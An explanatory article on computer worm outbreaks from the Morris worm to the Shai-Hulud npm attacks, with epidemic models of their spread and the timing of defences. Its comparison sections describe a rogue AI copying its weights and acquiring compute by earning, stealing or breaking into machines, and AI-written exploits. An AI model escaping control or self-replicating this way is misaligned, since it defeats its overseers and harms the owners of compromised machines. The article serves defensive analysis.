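# Computer worms, botnets and antivirus defence as a case between pathogens and rogue AI

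## The Morris worm and the comparison with germs and AI

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without a person's help. Worms spread between machines much as germs spread between hosts, and computer scientists describe them with words borrowed from biology, such as infection, host, virus and immunity. Unlike germs, which mutate at random, worms are written by people and follow fixed instructions. More recently, people have also compared worms with rogue AI, meaning an AI system that acts outside the control of its developer and its operator. Such a system could copy itself as a worm does, and could also work out new methods as it spreads. The worm outbreaks since 1988 are the closest thing to experience of containing such a system.

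On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student in computer science at Cornell, released a worm onto the Internet. *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, by the Purdue computer scientist Eugene Spafford, called it the first major network-wide attack on computer systems. The Internet was small by later standards and belonged mostly to researchers. *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office, put the network's size at over 500 networks and 60,000 computers, with no organisation in charge of the whole.

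In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit upheld Morris's conviction and said the worm's purpose was to show that security on the network was inadequate. Morris meant it to spread widely, use little computing time and escape notice, and he released it from a machine at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) so that nobody would trace it to Cornell. Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, was more cautious about the motive because Morris had not yet made a public statement. Spafford found no code meant to damage computers, but he doubted that the release was an accident because the worm had no mechanism to stop it spreading.

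### The ways in, and what the worm lacked

Morris's program had four ways into a machine. Two relied on vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software that let an outsider do something forbidden. One flaw was in the program that routed mail between computers, where many suppliers had left a testing feature switched on. The other was in a small utility that gave out information about a machine's users and accepted more input than it had room for. The worm carried an exploit, which is code that uses a vulnerability, for each flaw. It could also get in without a software flaw, by guessing passwords or by using people's lists of other computers that could log in without a password. Some sites told Spafford that simple guesses had broken more than half of their passwords.

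A payload is whatever malicious code does or carries apart from spreading. The Lehigh virus of 1987, one of GAO's examples, copied itself to four disks and then destroyed the computer's file system. The Morris worm had no payload. Analysts decompiled it, turning the machine code back into something a programmer can read, and Donn Seeley went through the result in *A Tour of the Worm*. He found that the worm deleted no files except its own, altered no existing files and sent none of the guessed passwords back to Morris. It also had no means of receiving orders, so Morris could not call it back once he had released it. A botnet, by contrast, is a set of infected machines that take orders from whoever controls them.

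The lack of damage was the author's choice, not a property of worms. Computer experts told GAO that, with a few changes, the worm could have erased files or gone unnoticed for weeks while it altered them.

### Why it overloaded the machines it infected

The worm brought computers down because Morris misjudged how many copies would build up on each machine. Several copies on one machine would slow it and give the worm away, so he had each new copy look for another already running. If it found one, the two compared random numbers and the loser was supposed to shut down. Morris foresaw that a defender could exploit this check by running a harmless program that posed as a copy, so he added an exception. The Second Circuit described the exception as a rule that the worm duplicated itself anyway every seventh time it was told that a copy was already running. Spafford and Seeley, who had read the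 code, instead reported that one copy in seven, chosen at random, skipped the check and so could never lose the draw. Both call such copies "immortal".

On either description, a machine holds about *n*/7 exempt copies after *n* arrivals, because nothing removes them. Ordinary copies remove one another, so their number should stay low however many arrive. The court found that Morris had underestimated *n*. Spafford's chronology records more than 225 attempts to infect a single physics department machine at the University of Chicago between midnight and 7.30 a.m., all from Cornell and all by one route. If every attempt had succeeded, about 32 exempt copies would have been running there. Morris had also counted on operators shutting each computer down every week or two, which would have killed the worm, but at that rate of arrival even weekly shutdowns would have been much too infrequent to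 keep the number of copies low.

Seeley also pointed out that a copy that lost the draw went on guessing passwords and attacking machines for some time before it quit. Each new copy started without its parent's record of which machines already had the worm, so parents and offspring kept reinfecting one another. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989), an analysis by two members of the MIT team that took the worm apart, describes timing errors as well. If several copies started within seconds of each other, or if the machine was too slow to answer in time, the check failed and the copies kept running. The extra copies slowed the machine further, which made the check fail more often.

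Seeley recorded the load on the computer science department's main machine at the University of Utah. The load is the average number of jobs waiting to run, and at that time of the evening it was normally between 0.5 and 2. The worm got in at 8.49 p.m. Pacific time. By 9.21 the load was 5, and by 10.01 it was 16. At 10.06 the machine reached its limit of 100 processes and became unusable. An administrator, Jeff Forys, killed the worms at 10.20, but 21 minutes later reinfection had pushed the load to 27.

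Eichin and Rochlis attribute the worm's failure to reinfection. A machine with several copies attacked more targets, so the worm spread faster than Morris expected, and reinfection also drew attention to it. The attacker's error gave defenders their early warning, and a version with a better rule for limiting reinfection might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

### How many computers it reached

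Nobody knows how many computers the worm infected. The usual figure of 6,000 comes from a television interview. On the Thursday evening, two MIT officials told a Boston camera crew that the Internet had 60,000 computers and that the worm had infected perhaps 10 percent of the 2,000 at MIT. Reporters applied the 10 percent to the 60,000. Eichin and Rochlis, who were there, call the 10 percent "a pure guess".

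Even a careful count at MIT would have been a poor guide to other sites, because the worm could run on only two makes of computer and sites differed in which computers they owned and how they had set them up. At the University of Pennsylvania, the worm made 210 attempts to infect machines in twelve hours, and all of them failed. At one centre of the research institute SRI, staff shut down more than 120 machines and found the worm on between a third and a half of them. A Harvard researcher who had polled users over the network told GAO that 1,000 to 3,000 was a more accurate total. Spafford wrote of less than 5 percent of machines, or fewer than 3,000. A total in the low thousands seems the safer estimate. Estimates of the cost are even less precise, and the Harvard researcher's ranged from $100,000 to $10 million.

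### How volunteers stopped it

Most of the people who stopped the worm were university programmers whom nobody had assigned to the job. Staff at the University of California, Berkeley, noticed an unusual load on a machine at about 10 p.m. Eastern time on the Wednesday, five hours after the worm's release. Before six the next morning, one of them, Keith Bostic, had mailed out a patch (a software update that removes a vulnerability) for the mail program. He also advised administrators to rename the compiler, a standard tool that the worm used to assemble itself on each new computer.

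On Thursday afternoon, Purdue staff found that the worm had reinfected patched machines, because the flaw in the user-information utility was still open. Berkeley posted a patch for that flaw in the evening, but it arrived garbled and many sites had to wait until Friday. Purdue meanwhile found a cruder remedy. The worm always stored a file under the same name in the same place, so an administrator could block infection by creating an empty directory there with that name. Teams at MIT and Berkeley finished decompiling the program on Friday morning, and by that evening, according to GAO, the worm was gone from most sites.

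Many administrators had disconnected their machines from the network. Eichin and Rochlis judged that full isolation worked, though it left a site with no network. Turning off only the mail did not work, because the worm had other ways in, and it also stopped warnings from arriving. The worst case was Morris's own warning. Alarmed at how fast the worm was spreading, he telephoned a friend at Harvard, Andy Sudduth, who at 3.34 on Thursday morning posted an anonymous message with three steps for stopping it. The message got no further than a relay computer that its operators had taken off the network for protection. Eichin and Rochlis put the delay there at 20 hours, but the time stamps they reproduce show nearly two days, which agrees with Seeley. The appeals court blamed a clogged network, but Seeley's explanation, that people had shut the relay down to fight the worm, fits the record better.

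Other messages were also delayed. A warning that Spafford sent at 8.18 that morning reached the University of Maryland at nine at night. The MIT and Berkeley groups could exchange findings and finish the analysis largely because they never cut their outside connections. Some other sites were still off the network almost a month later. GAO heard that several software makers had supplied no patches for the two flaws more than a month after the outbreak.

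At a meeting on 8 November, government and university specialists concluded that the worm had been stopped quickly almost entirely thanks to programmers who happened to know and trust each other. There had been no plan, and people who found the worm did not know whom to call. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which had built the Internet's first network, responded by founding the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University, the first body of its kind. GAO dates the founding to mid-November, while Spafford says it followed a separate break-in on 29 November, so soon after the worm. CERT began with five staff and over 100 outside specialists on call, and it could recommend measures but not order them.

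The *New York Times* named Morris three days after the worm's release. A court sentenced him to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

### Where the biological language came from

The idea of a program that reproduces is older than the Internet and at first had nothing to do with disease. In the late 1940s and early 1950s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could build another like itself. It would need a description of itself, a mechanism to build whatever the description specified, and a way to copy the description into the new machine. Living cells turned out to work in much the same way, with DNA as the description.

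The terms "worm" and "virus" came from science fiction. Spafford traces "worm" to John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* (1975), in which programs called tapeworms live inside computers and spread from one to the next. Researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory took the word from Brunner for experimental programs that moved around a network doing useful work. "Virus" appeared earlier, in David Gerrold's stories about a program called VIRUS. Its inventor plans to sell a cure called VACCINE, but noise on a telephone line mutates VIRUS, and VACCINE stops working.

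In 1984 Fred Cohen, a student at the University of Southern California, formally defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by altering them to include "a possibly evolved copy of itself". He also proved that no program can recognise every virus without error. In current usage, which is close to Cohen's, a computer virus is code that copies itself by attaching to other programs or files, and it runs when they run. A worm is a standalone program. The Morris worm changed no other program and so counts as a worm, though the press and GAO called it a virus. People also use "worm" loosely for programs that spread when somebody opens an email attachment.

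Eichin and Rochlis preferred "virus" to "worm". A biological virus can reproduce only by entering a cell and using the cell's machinery to make copies. They argued that Morris's program did the same if the host is a single running process, because it tricked such a process into starting a new copy. Spafford answered that terms for computer professionals should not require a degree in biology. The dispute had little practical importance, but it depended on what counts as the host and what the invader has to take from it, and the same question arises with AI.

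Gerrold's mutating program and Cohen's "possibly evolved" copy both suggest variation that arises by itself. The Morris worm did not vary in this way, and its copies only scrambled the order in which they attacked machines. A random change to a program nearly always breaks it, so new strains of a worm come from people who edit the code. Eichin and Rochlis worried that someone would do this and release a "damaging mutated strain". Adding a destructive line or two would have been enough, so the teams at MIT and Berkeley kept their decompiled version private.

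### Pathogen, worm and rogue AI

The table lists the differences that matter for defence. A model's weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI system, and anyone who has them can run it.

| | Pathogen | Worm | Rogue AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it copies | Its genes, with the cell or particle that carries them | Its own program, usually small | Its weights, often very large, and the software that runs them |
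| What it needs from a host | Nutrients or, for a virus, the machinery of the cell | A computer of the right type with an open vulnerability, a weak password or misplaced trust | Powerful processors, memory and storage, or money to rent them |
| Where variation comes from | Blind mutation and exchange of genes, which natural selection then sorts | People who edit the code and release a new version | The model's own reasoning during an attack; also people who retrain it |
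| Whether it chooses its targets | No; it goes where contact takes it | Only by fixed rule, from lists and random numbers | Yes; it can examine a target and decide whether and how to attack |
| Whether a person stands behind it | Usually not | Yes, an author whom police may find and punishment may deter | Somebody trained it and somebody ran it, but nobody directs it any longer |
| Who defends | The immune system, doctors, public health authorities | Software makers, administrators, antivirus firms, response teams | The same people, with AI developers, data centre operators and AI systems of their own |

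The rogue AI column describes a possibility, and some cases fall between the columns. An AI worm, for example, uses a language model to decide how to attack each machine it reaches, but it can have a human author like any other worm. Researchers have been building AI worms under laboratory conditions since 2024.

In one respect a self-copying AI is worse placed than the worm, because far fewer machines can run a large model. In *AI Replication* (2024), the security researcher Chris Rohlf listed what such a model would have to acquire: specialised graphics processors, storage, memory and the means to pay for them. It could earn the money, steal it, or break into computers and use their capacity without paying. By contrast, the first piece of Morris's worm to reach a new machine was 99 lines of code, and a university computer of 1988 had room for dozens of copies of the whole program.

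Rohlf also thought the models of October 2024 couldn't find and exploit vulnerabilities by themselves. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study from the research non-profit GovAI, Halstead and Righetti (2026) report that AI systems can now do both against real software, and that they got dramatically better at writing exploits in 2026 with Claude Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic. This matters as much for worms with human authors as for rogue AI. Halstead and Righetti identify the main bottleneck to a destructive worm as the need for very powerful exploits that require no action by the user, give extensive control of the machine and work against widely used software. In their risk model, the attackers are always human and use AI to get past this bottleneck.

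Within hours, Morris regretted releasing the worm and tried to tell people how to stop it. Investigators found him and a court punished him, which may have deterred some others, but according to Halstead and Righetti, individual hackers still launched large worms regularly between 1998 and 2005. Rohlf doubts that the threat of punishment would work on an AI agent, because "there is no cost you can extract from a large vector of numbers." The people who build and run AI systems can still be deterred, but that helps only while they still control the system.

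Worms and AI differ in kind in how they vary and choose targets, so these two traits matter most for interpreting the historical record. People have eventually contained every large worm so far, but it is an open question how much of that success depended on the code being unable to reason.

The Morris worm supplies evidence on both sides. An empty directory stopped it at Purdue only because every copy used the same file name and none could try another. Renaming the compiler worked for a similar reason. The worm could run on two makes of computer, and both had the same flaw in the user-information utility, but its exploit for that flaw worked on only one of them. Spafford estimated that a programmer could have written the missing code in hours, but no copy of the worm ever did. A competent human intruder would probably have got past all three obstacles, and so might a program that could notice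 a failure and look for its cause.

Once an administrator had closed both flaws and changed the weak passwords, even a clever attacker would have needed a new vulnerability to get in. Physical disconnection also did not depend on the worm being unintelligent. It is hard to say how much of the overload that prompted the defence was Morris's mistake and how much was due to the worm's limitations. Morris could have avoided it with better arithmetic, but a program able to monitor the load on its host and hold back would have corrected the mistake after release, which neither he nor the worm could do.

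## How fast worms spread and how quickly a defence must act

Volunteers took about two days to clear the Morris worm from most sites. In 2003 another worm infected nearly every computer vulnerable to it within ten minutes, long before any network operator began to block it. The equations epidemiologists use for germs explain much of the difference, and defenders can also use them to calculate how quickly they must act.

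### The growth equation

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, applied the simplest of these equations to worms that try Internet addresses at random. Call the infected share of all vulnerable machines *i*. At the start, when nearly all vulnerable machines are still clean, each infected machine infects *K* others per hour. Later on, a share *i* of the vulnerable machines it finds already have the worm, so it adds only *K*(1 − *i*) per hour. Multiplying by the share of machines doing the infecting gives the growth of the outbreak:

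*di/dt* = *K* · *i* · (1 − *i*)

The solution is an S-shaped curve, the logistic:

*i*(*t*) = e^(*K*(*t* − *T*)) / (1 + e^(*K*(*t* − *T*)))

Here *T* is the moment when half of the vulnerable machines have the worm. Well before *T*, the number of infected machines grows exponentially, with a doubling time of ln 2/*K*, or about 0.69/*K*. After *T*, growth slows because most attempts reach machines that already have the worm. If the outbreak starts from one machine among *N*, *i* is 1/*N* at time zero, so *T* is roughly ln(*N*)/*K*.

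*K* itself follows from how fast the worm scans and how common its victims are. An Internet address was then a 32-bit number, so there were 2^32 of them, about 4.3 billion. A random probe reaches a vulnerable machine with probability *N*/2^32, and a machine that sends *r* probes per hour therefore has

*K* = *r* · *N* / 2^32

Doubling the number of vulnerable machines speeds up a worm exactly as much as doubling its scanning rate, so Staniford and colleagues expected worm authors to look for flaws in the most widely used software. Likewise, patching half of the vulnerable machines halves *K*.

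In the model, nobody patches or cleans a machine during the outbreak, all infected machines scan equally fast, and infecting the same machine a second time makes no difference. The last assumption is false for the Morris worm, because its extra copies attacked more targets.

### Code Red

Code Red attacked Microsoft's web server software in July 2001, through a vulnerability that Microsoft had patched on 26 June. Its first version barely spread, because every copy started its random number generator from the same value and so tried the same addresses in the same order. The number of victims grew only linearly. On 19 July somebody released a nearly identical version in which each copy tried different addresses. Moore, Shannon and claffy, in *Code-Red*, counted more than 359,000 infected addresses in under 14 hours by monitoring a large block of unused addresses. This worked because a worm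 that scans at random inevitably contacts unused addresses, which receive hardly any legitimate traffic.

Staniford and colleagues fitted the logistic curve to the probes arriving at one organisation, the Chemical Abstracts Service, and got a *K* of about 1.8 per hour. For 360,000 machines, ln(*N*) is 12.8, so a single infection should reach half of them after 12.8/1.8, or 7.1 hours. This agrees well with the record, since the new version appeared at about 10.00 UTC and the fitted curve reaches its halfway point at about 16.54, 6.9 hours later. A logistic curve's steepest slope is *KN*/4, which here is 2,700 new infections a minute. Moore and colleagues measured a peak of just over 2,000 a minute, though their data had a gap at the critical moment. Their fit gave a slightly lower *K* of 1.6.

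The formula for *K* is less accurate. A typical infected machine sent about 11 probes per second, which should have given a *K* of 3.3 per hour, nearly twice the fitted value. Presumably many probes were lost or blocked by firewalls, and many machines scanned more slowly than the typical one.

By the same calculation, Code Red needed about five of its seven hours to infect the first 10,000 machines. An outbreak stays small for most of its duration, when it is easiest to stop but few people have noticed it. However, Staniford and colleagues warned that a worm released with a list of likely targets would get through this slow phase in seconds.

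Code Red stopped spreading at midnight UTC because its author had programmed it to. A few machines with wrong clocks kept spreading it, and the outbreak resumed on 1 August with a *K* of about 0.7. Since the program had not changed, Staniford and colleagues inferred that only about 40 percent of the vulnerable machines were left and that owners had fixed the rest in eleven days. Moore and colleagues nevertheless counted about 275,000 infected addresses that day, more than three quarters of the July figure. The two results are hard to reconcile, though some machines change address and get counted twice, and *K* also depends on how well the remaining machines were connected. Either way, extensive patching had slowed the worm but did not prevent a second large outbreak.

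### Slammer

Slammer, also called Sapphire, began to spread shortly before 05.30 UTC on 25 January 2003. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software for which a patch had been available for months. Slammer fitted into a single packet of 404 bytes and needed no answer from its target, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its connection allowed. Code Red had to wait for each target to answer, so network delays limited its speed. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) estimated in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that each infected machine sent an average of 4,000 probes per second, several hundred times Code Red's rate.

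Slammer reportedly doubled its infected population every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, with each copy infecting about seven machines a minute (the rate *K*). These two figures are inconsistent in the logistic model. At seven infections a minute, one machine takes about 8.5 seconds on average to find one victim, but the total doubles in 5.9 seconds because the new victims start infecting others as well. If 8.5 seconds is the true doubling time, *K* was about 4.9 per minute. The scanning rate and a population of 75,000 give 4.2, so 4.9 looks more plausible than seven, although 75,000 is a minimum because a flaw in the worm's random number generator hid some infected machines from the monitors. The 37 minutes often quoted as Code Red's doubling time has the same problem, since a *K* of 1.6 per hour gives a doubling time of 26 minutes.

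With a *K* of 4.9 per minute, one infection would reach half of 75,000 machines in 2.3 minutes and 90 percent in under three. With a *K* of 7, it would reach half in 1.6 minutes. Slammer followed the curve at first but then fell behind, taking up to ten minutes to reach 90 percent. After about three minutes, its total scanning rate levelled off at 55 million probes per second, whereas 75,000 machines sending 4,000 each would have produced 300 million. The copies were filling the network links they shared, and some networks failed altogether.

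Slammer had no payload, but its traffic alone disabled cash machines and led airlines to cancel flights. Within an hour, which was quick for the time, many network operators were blocking the worm's traffic. This was easy because it used a port (a numbered channel for one kind of traffic) that little else needed. Blocking relieved the networks, but by then almost every vulnerable machine was infected. Moore and colleagues concluded that only an automatic defence could limit a worm this fast. They also pointed out that less popular software was no longer safe. A worm like Slammer could infect all the machines in a vulnerable population of fewer than 20,000 in under an hour, although populations that small had once seemed too thinly spread for a worm to find.

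### The threshold, and why patching alone could not reach it

So far the model has no cure. Suppose that people clean infected machines at a rate *d*, so that a machine stays infected for 1/*d* hours on average. The equation becomes

*di/dt* = *K* · *i* · (1 − *i*) − *d* · *i*

At the start *i* is close to zero, so the right-hand side is roughly (*K* − *d*) · *i*. The outbreak grows if *K*/*d* is above 1 and dies out if it is below. *K*/*d* is the number of machines that each infected machine infects before somebody cleans it, and epidemiologists call this number the basic reproduction number.

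Now let a share *v* of the machines be immune, for instance because their owners have patched them. Only 1 − *v* of the former targets remain, so *K* shrinks to *K*(1 − *v*). The outbreak cannot grow once *K*(1 − *v*) is below *d*, which means once *v* exceeds

1 − *d*/*K*

The same expression has a second use when cleaning a machine does not make it immune. Restarting a computer removed Code Red from its memory but left the vulnerability open, and on 19 July many machines caught the worm again while their owners were installing the patch. In such a case the infection persists, settling at a fraction 1 − *d*/*K* of the vulnerable machines.

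If administrators had taken a day on average to clean a machine, Code Red's *K*/*d* would have been 1.8 × 24, or 43, and 98 percent of machines would have had to be immune to stop it. With the *K* of 0.7 seen in August, the ratio would still have been 17. For Slammer, the ratio would have been nearly 300 even if administrators had cleaned every machine within an hour, and 99.7 percent of machines would have had to be immune. Patching a machine protected that machine but did little to protect others. Real repair was slower than in these examples. Most owners of vulnerable machines took sixteen days to close the hole that Code Red used, and thousands still hadn't after six weeks.

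### How fast a quarantine has to be

If defenders cannot fix machines in time, they can try to block the traffic between them. Moore, Shannon and colleagues used simulations in *Internet Quarantine* (2003) to work out how fast such blocking would need to be, regardless of the technology used.

The researchers simulated two ways of containing a worm. Address blocking refuses all traffic from machines known to be infected, so the defence has to discover each new victim separately. Content filtering refuses any message that contains the worm's signature, a pattern of bytes that identifies it, so one discovery is enough to stop every copy. The simulated worm resembled Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines and 10 probes per second. In the first simulations, every machine on the Internet took part in the defence and received each warning at the same moment. The researchers ran at least 100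 outbreaks for each setting and counted a defence as fully effective if, in 95 percent of them, it kept infections below 1 percent after 24 hours.

A few lucky hits early on make a large difference to how far a worm spreads later, so the defence was planned for bad luck. After four hours without any defence, the simulated worm had infected 55 percent of machines on average, and 80 percent at the unlucky end of the range.

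Address blocking worked if the defence reacted within 20 minutes. This limit follows from the threshold in the previous section. The formula gives the simulated worm a *K* of 3 per hour, so an infected machine takes 20 minutes on average to find its first victim. Blocking the machine sooner keeps *K*/*d* below 1. With content filtering, the defence had two hours to react. The worm spreads unchecked until the signature goes out, and the filters then stop it everywhere, so the deadline is the time the worm needs to reach 1 percent of its targets.

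Faster worms shorten both deadlines. At 100 probes per second, keeping infections to 10 percent required a reaction within 3 minutes for address blocking or 18 minutes for content filtering. At 1,000 probes per second, the limit for content filtering was 2 minutes. Slammer scanned faster than that but had fewer targets, so by the formula for *K* it was equivalent to a Code Red with about 800 probes per second. A filter against it would have had to be in place across the whole Internet within two or three minutes, but operators took most of an hour.

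Content filtering outperforms address blocking only if all copies of a worm look alike. Moore and colleagues note that if a worm changed its form with every infection, each copy would need its own signature. For a worm like Code Red, the defenders' deadline would then drop from two hours to 20 minutes, the same as with address blocking. This is one of the few older estimates of how much time defenders would lose against code that rewrites itself, as a worm driven by a language model might.

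Universal participation was unrealistic, so the second round used a map of 11,582 real networks, populated with 338,652 machines that Code Red had infected. With content filtering and a two-hour reaction, filters at the edges of three quarters of all customer networks let the worm infect more than a quarter of its targets. Filters at the 40 largest Internet providers kept infections below 5 percent, because most traffic crosses those providers' lines. Against a worm ten times as fast, even the 100 largest providers could not hold infections below 18 percent, no matter how quickly they reacted, because their filters missed about 1 percent of the routes between machines and the worm could spread that far through those routes in 24 hours.

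Defenders can also slow the worm. Matthew Williamson of Hewlett-Packard's research laboratory proposed limiting how many new machines any computer may contact per second, which ordinary users would hardly notice. Moore and colleagues estimate that this could slow a worm by up to a factor of ten if every computer did it. The worm would still spread exponentially, but defenders would have up to ten times as long to act.

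### When machines have unequal connections

A scanning worm can reach any address from anywhere, so treating all machines alike is reasonable. The viruses of the 1990s spread between people who shared floppy disks or exchanged email, and some people have far more of these contacts than others.

Kephart and White of IBM were the first to study properly how computer viruses spread, in a 1991 paper that modelled computers as points in a random network. They found that even limited defences work as long as the infection rate stays below a critical threshold. Their follow-up, *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993), compared these models with records of real incidents in a large group of PCs. Only a small fraction of known viruses appeared in the records, partly because many had infection rates below the threshold. Infections by the viruses that did spread grew more slowly than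 exponentially, which would fit the models if people swapped software mostly within small circles.

*Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, 2001) starts from a puzzle in the records of 814 viruses from 1996 to 2000. Most disappeared within two months, but the survivors had a typical lifetime of 6 to 14 months, depending on the type, even though antivirus firms usually had a remedy within days or weeks. They infected only a tiny share of computers throughout that time. In the standard model, an infection can persist at such a low level only if its spreading rate is almost exactly at the threshold, and hundreds of unrelated viruses are unlikely to all meet that condition.

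Their explanation was that the threshold disappears if connections are uneven enough. Let λ be the rate at which an infection passes along a link, divided by the rate of cure. If every machine has the same number of links, *k*, the threshold for λ is 1/*k*. If the numbers differ, it becomes

λc = ⟨*k*⟩ / ⟨*k*²⟩

where the angle brackets mean an average over all machines. Squaring gives great weight to the hubs, the few machines with very many links. They matter twice over, since they are the most likely to catch an infection and the most able to pass it on. Take 1,000 machines of which 990 have 3 links and ten have 100. The average is about 4 links, but the ten hubs lower the threshold to a seventh of what it would be if everyone had 4.

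In a scale-free network, the number of machines with *k* links falls off only as a power of *k*, so there are always some enormous hubs. As the network grows, ⟨*k*²⟩ grows without limit and the threshold goes to zero. Any infection can then persist, however weakly it spreads, though a weak one reaches very few machines. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani simulated a network with an average of six links per machine, where the ordinary threshold would be 0.167. By their formula, an infection with a λ of only 0.065 still survives on about 1 percent of those machines.

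This fits the puzzle, but part of the argument is weak. The paper assumes that email contacts have the same structure as the Internet because email travels over it, but a person's address book has little to do with the layout of cables and routers. Small circles of people swapping disks would also produce slow growth. Long survival doesn't require an unusual network either if many users never install the remedy, and the paper says that the lifetimes depended more on when people took precautions than on when a remedy existed.

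May and Lloyd objected in the same year that real networks are finite, which limits the number of links the largest hub can have and brings the threshold back. In reply, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani calculated this threshold in *Epidemic dynamics in finite size scale-free networks*. For one typical kind of scale-free network with 10,000 machines, it was about a tenth of the threshold in an evenly connected network with the same average number of links, and it fell further as the network grew. A later review, *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), also took the view that a finite threshold is no reason to ignore uneven connections.

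*Thresholds for virus spread on networks* (Draief, Ganesh and Massoulie, 2006) avoids the question of infinite size by giving a condition that applies to any network. If few machines are infected at first, the outbreak stays small as long as the cure rate divided by the infection rate is larger than the network's spectral radius. This number is the largest eigenvalue of the table recording which machines are linked, and it equals *k* in a network where every machine has *k* links. A single hub with 10,000 links raises it to at least 100, whatever the rest of the network looks like. In all these versions, protecting a hub helps defenders far more than protecting a machine picked at random.

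### Spreading along trust: Shai-Hulud

The clearest recent example of a worm with hubs is Shai-Hulud, which appeared in September 2025 in npm, the registry from which JavaScript programmers download code packages. When a programmer installs an infected package, the worm searches the computer for npm publishing credentials rather than scanning for other machines to infect. It then adds itself to the other packages that the programmer maintains and publishes them as new versions, exposing everyone who installs them.

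Only about one in 12,000 of Code Red's probes could have reached a vulnerable machine. A worm that spreads through software packages wastes hardly any attempts, because a stolen credential works on every package its owner may publish. Its reproduction number therefore depends on how many packages a maintainer has and how many other maintainers install an infected one before somebody removes it.

The first wave of the Shai-Hulud worm infected over 180 packages and the second, in November 2025, infected 640, according to SecurityWeek's *640 NPM Packages Infected in New ‘Shai-Hulud’ Supply Chain Attack*. CyberScoop put the second wave at almost 500. The worm also published its victims' secrets in new repositories (project folders) on the code-hosting site GitHub. The Hacker News (2025) reported a count by the security firm Wiz of more than 25,000 repositories, with 1,000 more every half hour.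 That is steady growth rather than repeated doubling, and it is a poor measure of victims because the 25,000 repositories belonged to only about 350 users, some 70 each. Kroll's *Shai-Hulud Returns with Mass Credential Theft* gives the same warning about repository counts and reports that the worm infected up to 100 packages per victim.

The outbreaks of 2026 were faster. On 11 May a group called TeamPCP got into the system that builds the TanStack packages, a popular family of web programming tools. Unit 42 (2026), the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, recorded 84 malicious versions across 42 of these packages within six minutes, and 373 versions of 169 npm packages by the end of the day. The six-minute burst came from one compromised system, so it shows how much a single hub can release at once, but it can't be used to estimate a doubling time. Somebody published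 the worm's source code the next day, and copycats followed. On 19 May attackers published 639 versions of 323 packages in one hour, according to TechRadar's *Mini Shai-Halud hackers publish over 600 compromised npm packages* (2026).

On 4 August a variant called ChainDrop began with the maintainer of keyv, a small storage library. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) reports more than 400 infected packages, which together had over 1.3 billion downloads a month. Unit 42 also found more than 400. Keyv alone had over 600 million downloads in the previous month, about 800,000 an hour. Far fewer people would have received a malicious version in any hour, because automated systems make many of the downloads and many projects stay on older versions. Even so, a few hundred packages can expose more computers than Slammer infected.

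Much of what worked against scanning worms doesn't work against this one. It never contacts unused addresses, so monitors like those that caught Code Red can't detect it. It spreads through ordinary downloads and uploads, which nobody can block wholesale. In 2002, Staniford and colleagues foresaw worms of this general kind, which spread more slowly inside normal traffic and are much harder to detect. But everything passes through one registry, which can withdraw an infected version for all users and cancel stolen credentials. Nobody had that power over the machines that Slammer infected. The accounts with the most dependants are also known in advance, so extra checks on those few maintainers should help more than spreading the same effort evenly.

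### Where the model fits computers worse than germs

The equation suits randomly scanning worms better than it suits most diseases, because Code Red contacted machines at random, while people meet family and colleagues far more often than strangers. The fit is worse in other respects.

Epidemiologists can usually treat infection and recovery as similar in speed because both take days or weeks. Worms infect machines in seconds or hours, but people take days to repair them. Moore and colleagues argue in the quarantine study that this undermines most of the earlier work on thresholds for computer viruses. The threshold exists, but unaided human response falls so far short of it that the threshold is of little use for planning.

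Immunity also works differently in computers than in people. A germ that kills or sickens one person may leave another untouched because bodies vary. Computers with the same unpatched program are nearly identical, so an exploit that works on one will usually work on the others, and installing the patch makes a machine completely immune to that exploit. A worm can infect almost its entire vulnerable population, as Slammer did, and then be unable to spread further until somebody finds another flaw.

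Outbreaks can also start and stop for reasons unrelated to contagion. Code Red switched itself off according to the date. Code Red II, a separate worm that used the same vulnerability, held Code Red back for a while in August 2001 and then shut down on 1 October, as its author had intended. Code Red II left a back door on the machines it infected, and a third worm, Nimda, used those back doors as one of at least five ways of spreading. Code Red II and Nimda also violated the assumption that contact is random. Code Red II sent only one probe in eight to a completely random address and aimed the rest at its own part of the network, where similar machines were more likely to be. Staniford and colleagues found its spread much harder to model than Code Red's.

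A worm's *K* can change quickly, whereas a germ's contagiousness is roughly fixed, at least over a few weeks. Slammer's *K* fell within minutes as its own traffic congested the network. Code Red's *K* rose because someone corrected its faulty random number generator. The earlier version hardly spread, but the corrected one, which appeared a week later, infected 359,000 machines.

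## How antivirus software recognizes malicious code

In the 2003 quarantine simulations, filters stopped every copy of a worm as soon as they had its signature. For most of the history of antivirus software, people produced such signatures by taking apart captured copies of the malicious code.

### From a captured copy to a match

Defenders often catch a new worm with a honeypot, an idle computer that they leave unpatched and watch closely. Nobody has a legitimate reason to contact it, so whatever breaks in is almost certainly malicious. Users also send in suspicious files, many through VirusTotal, a website that checks a file with more than 60 antivirus programs. An analyst isolates the malicious program, decompiles it, looks for a sequence of bytes that every copy contains, and checks that harmless programs don't contain it. The antivirus firm then sends the sequence to its customers' computers,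 where the software checks new files and blocks any that contain it.

*Automated Worm Fingerprinting*, a 2004 paper by Singh, Estan and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, says the analyst's part of this work takes hours or even days. Any computer the worm reaches before the update arrives is unprotected, and the honeypot is one of the early victims. A delay of a few days mattered little with viruses that travelled on floppy disks, but Code Red and Slammer each infected most of their targets within a day. Against worms that fast, a manually written signature is mainly useful for cleaning up and preventing reinfection.

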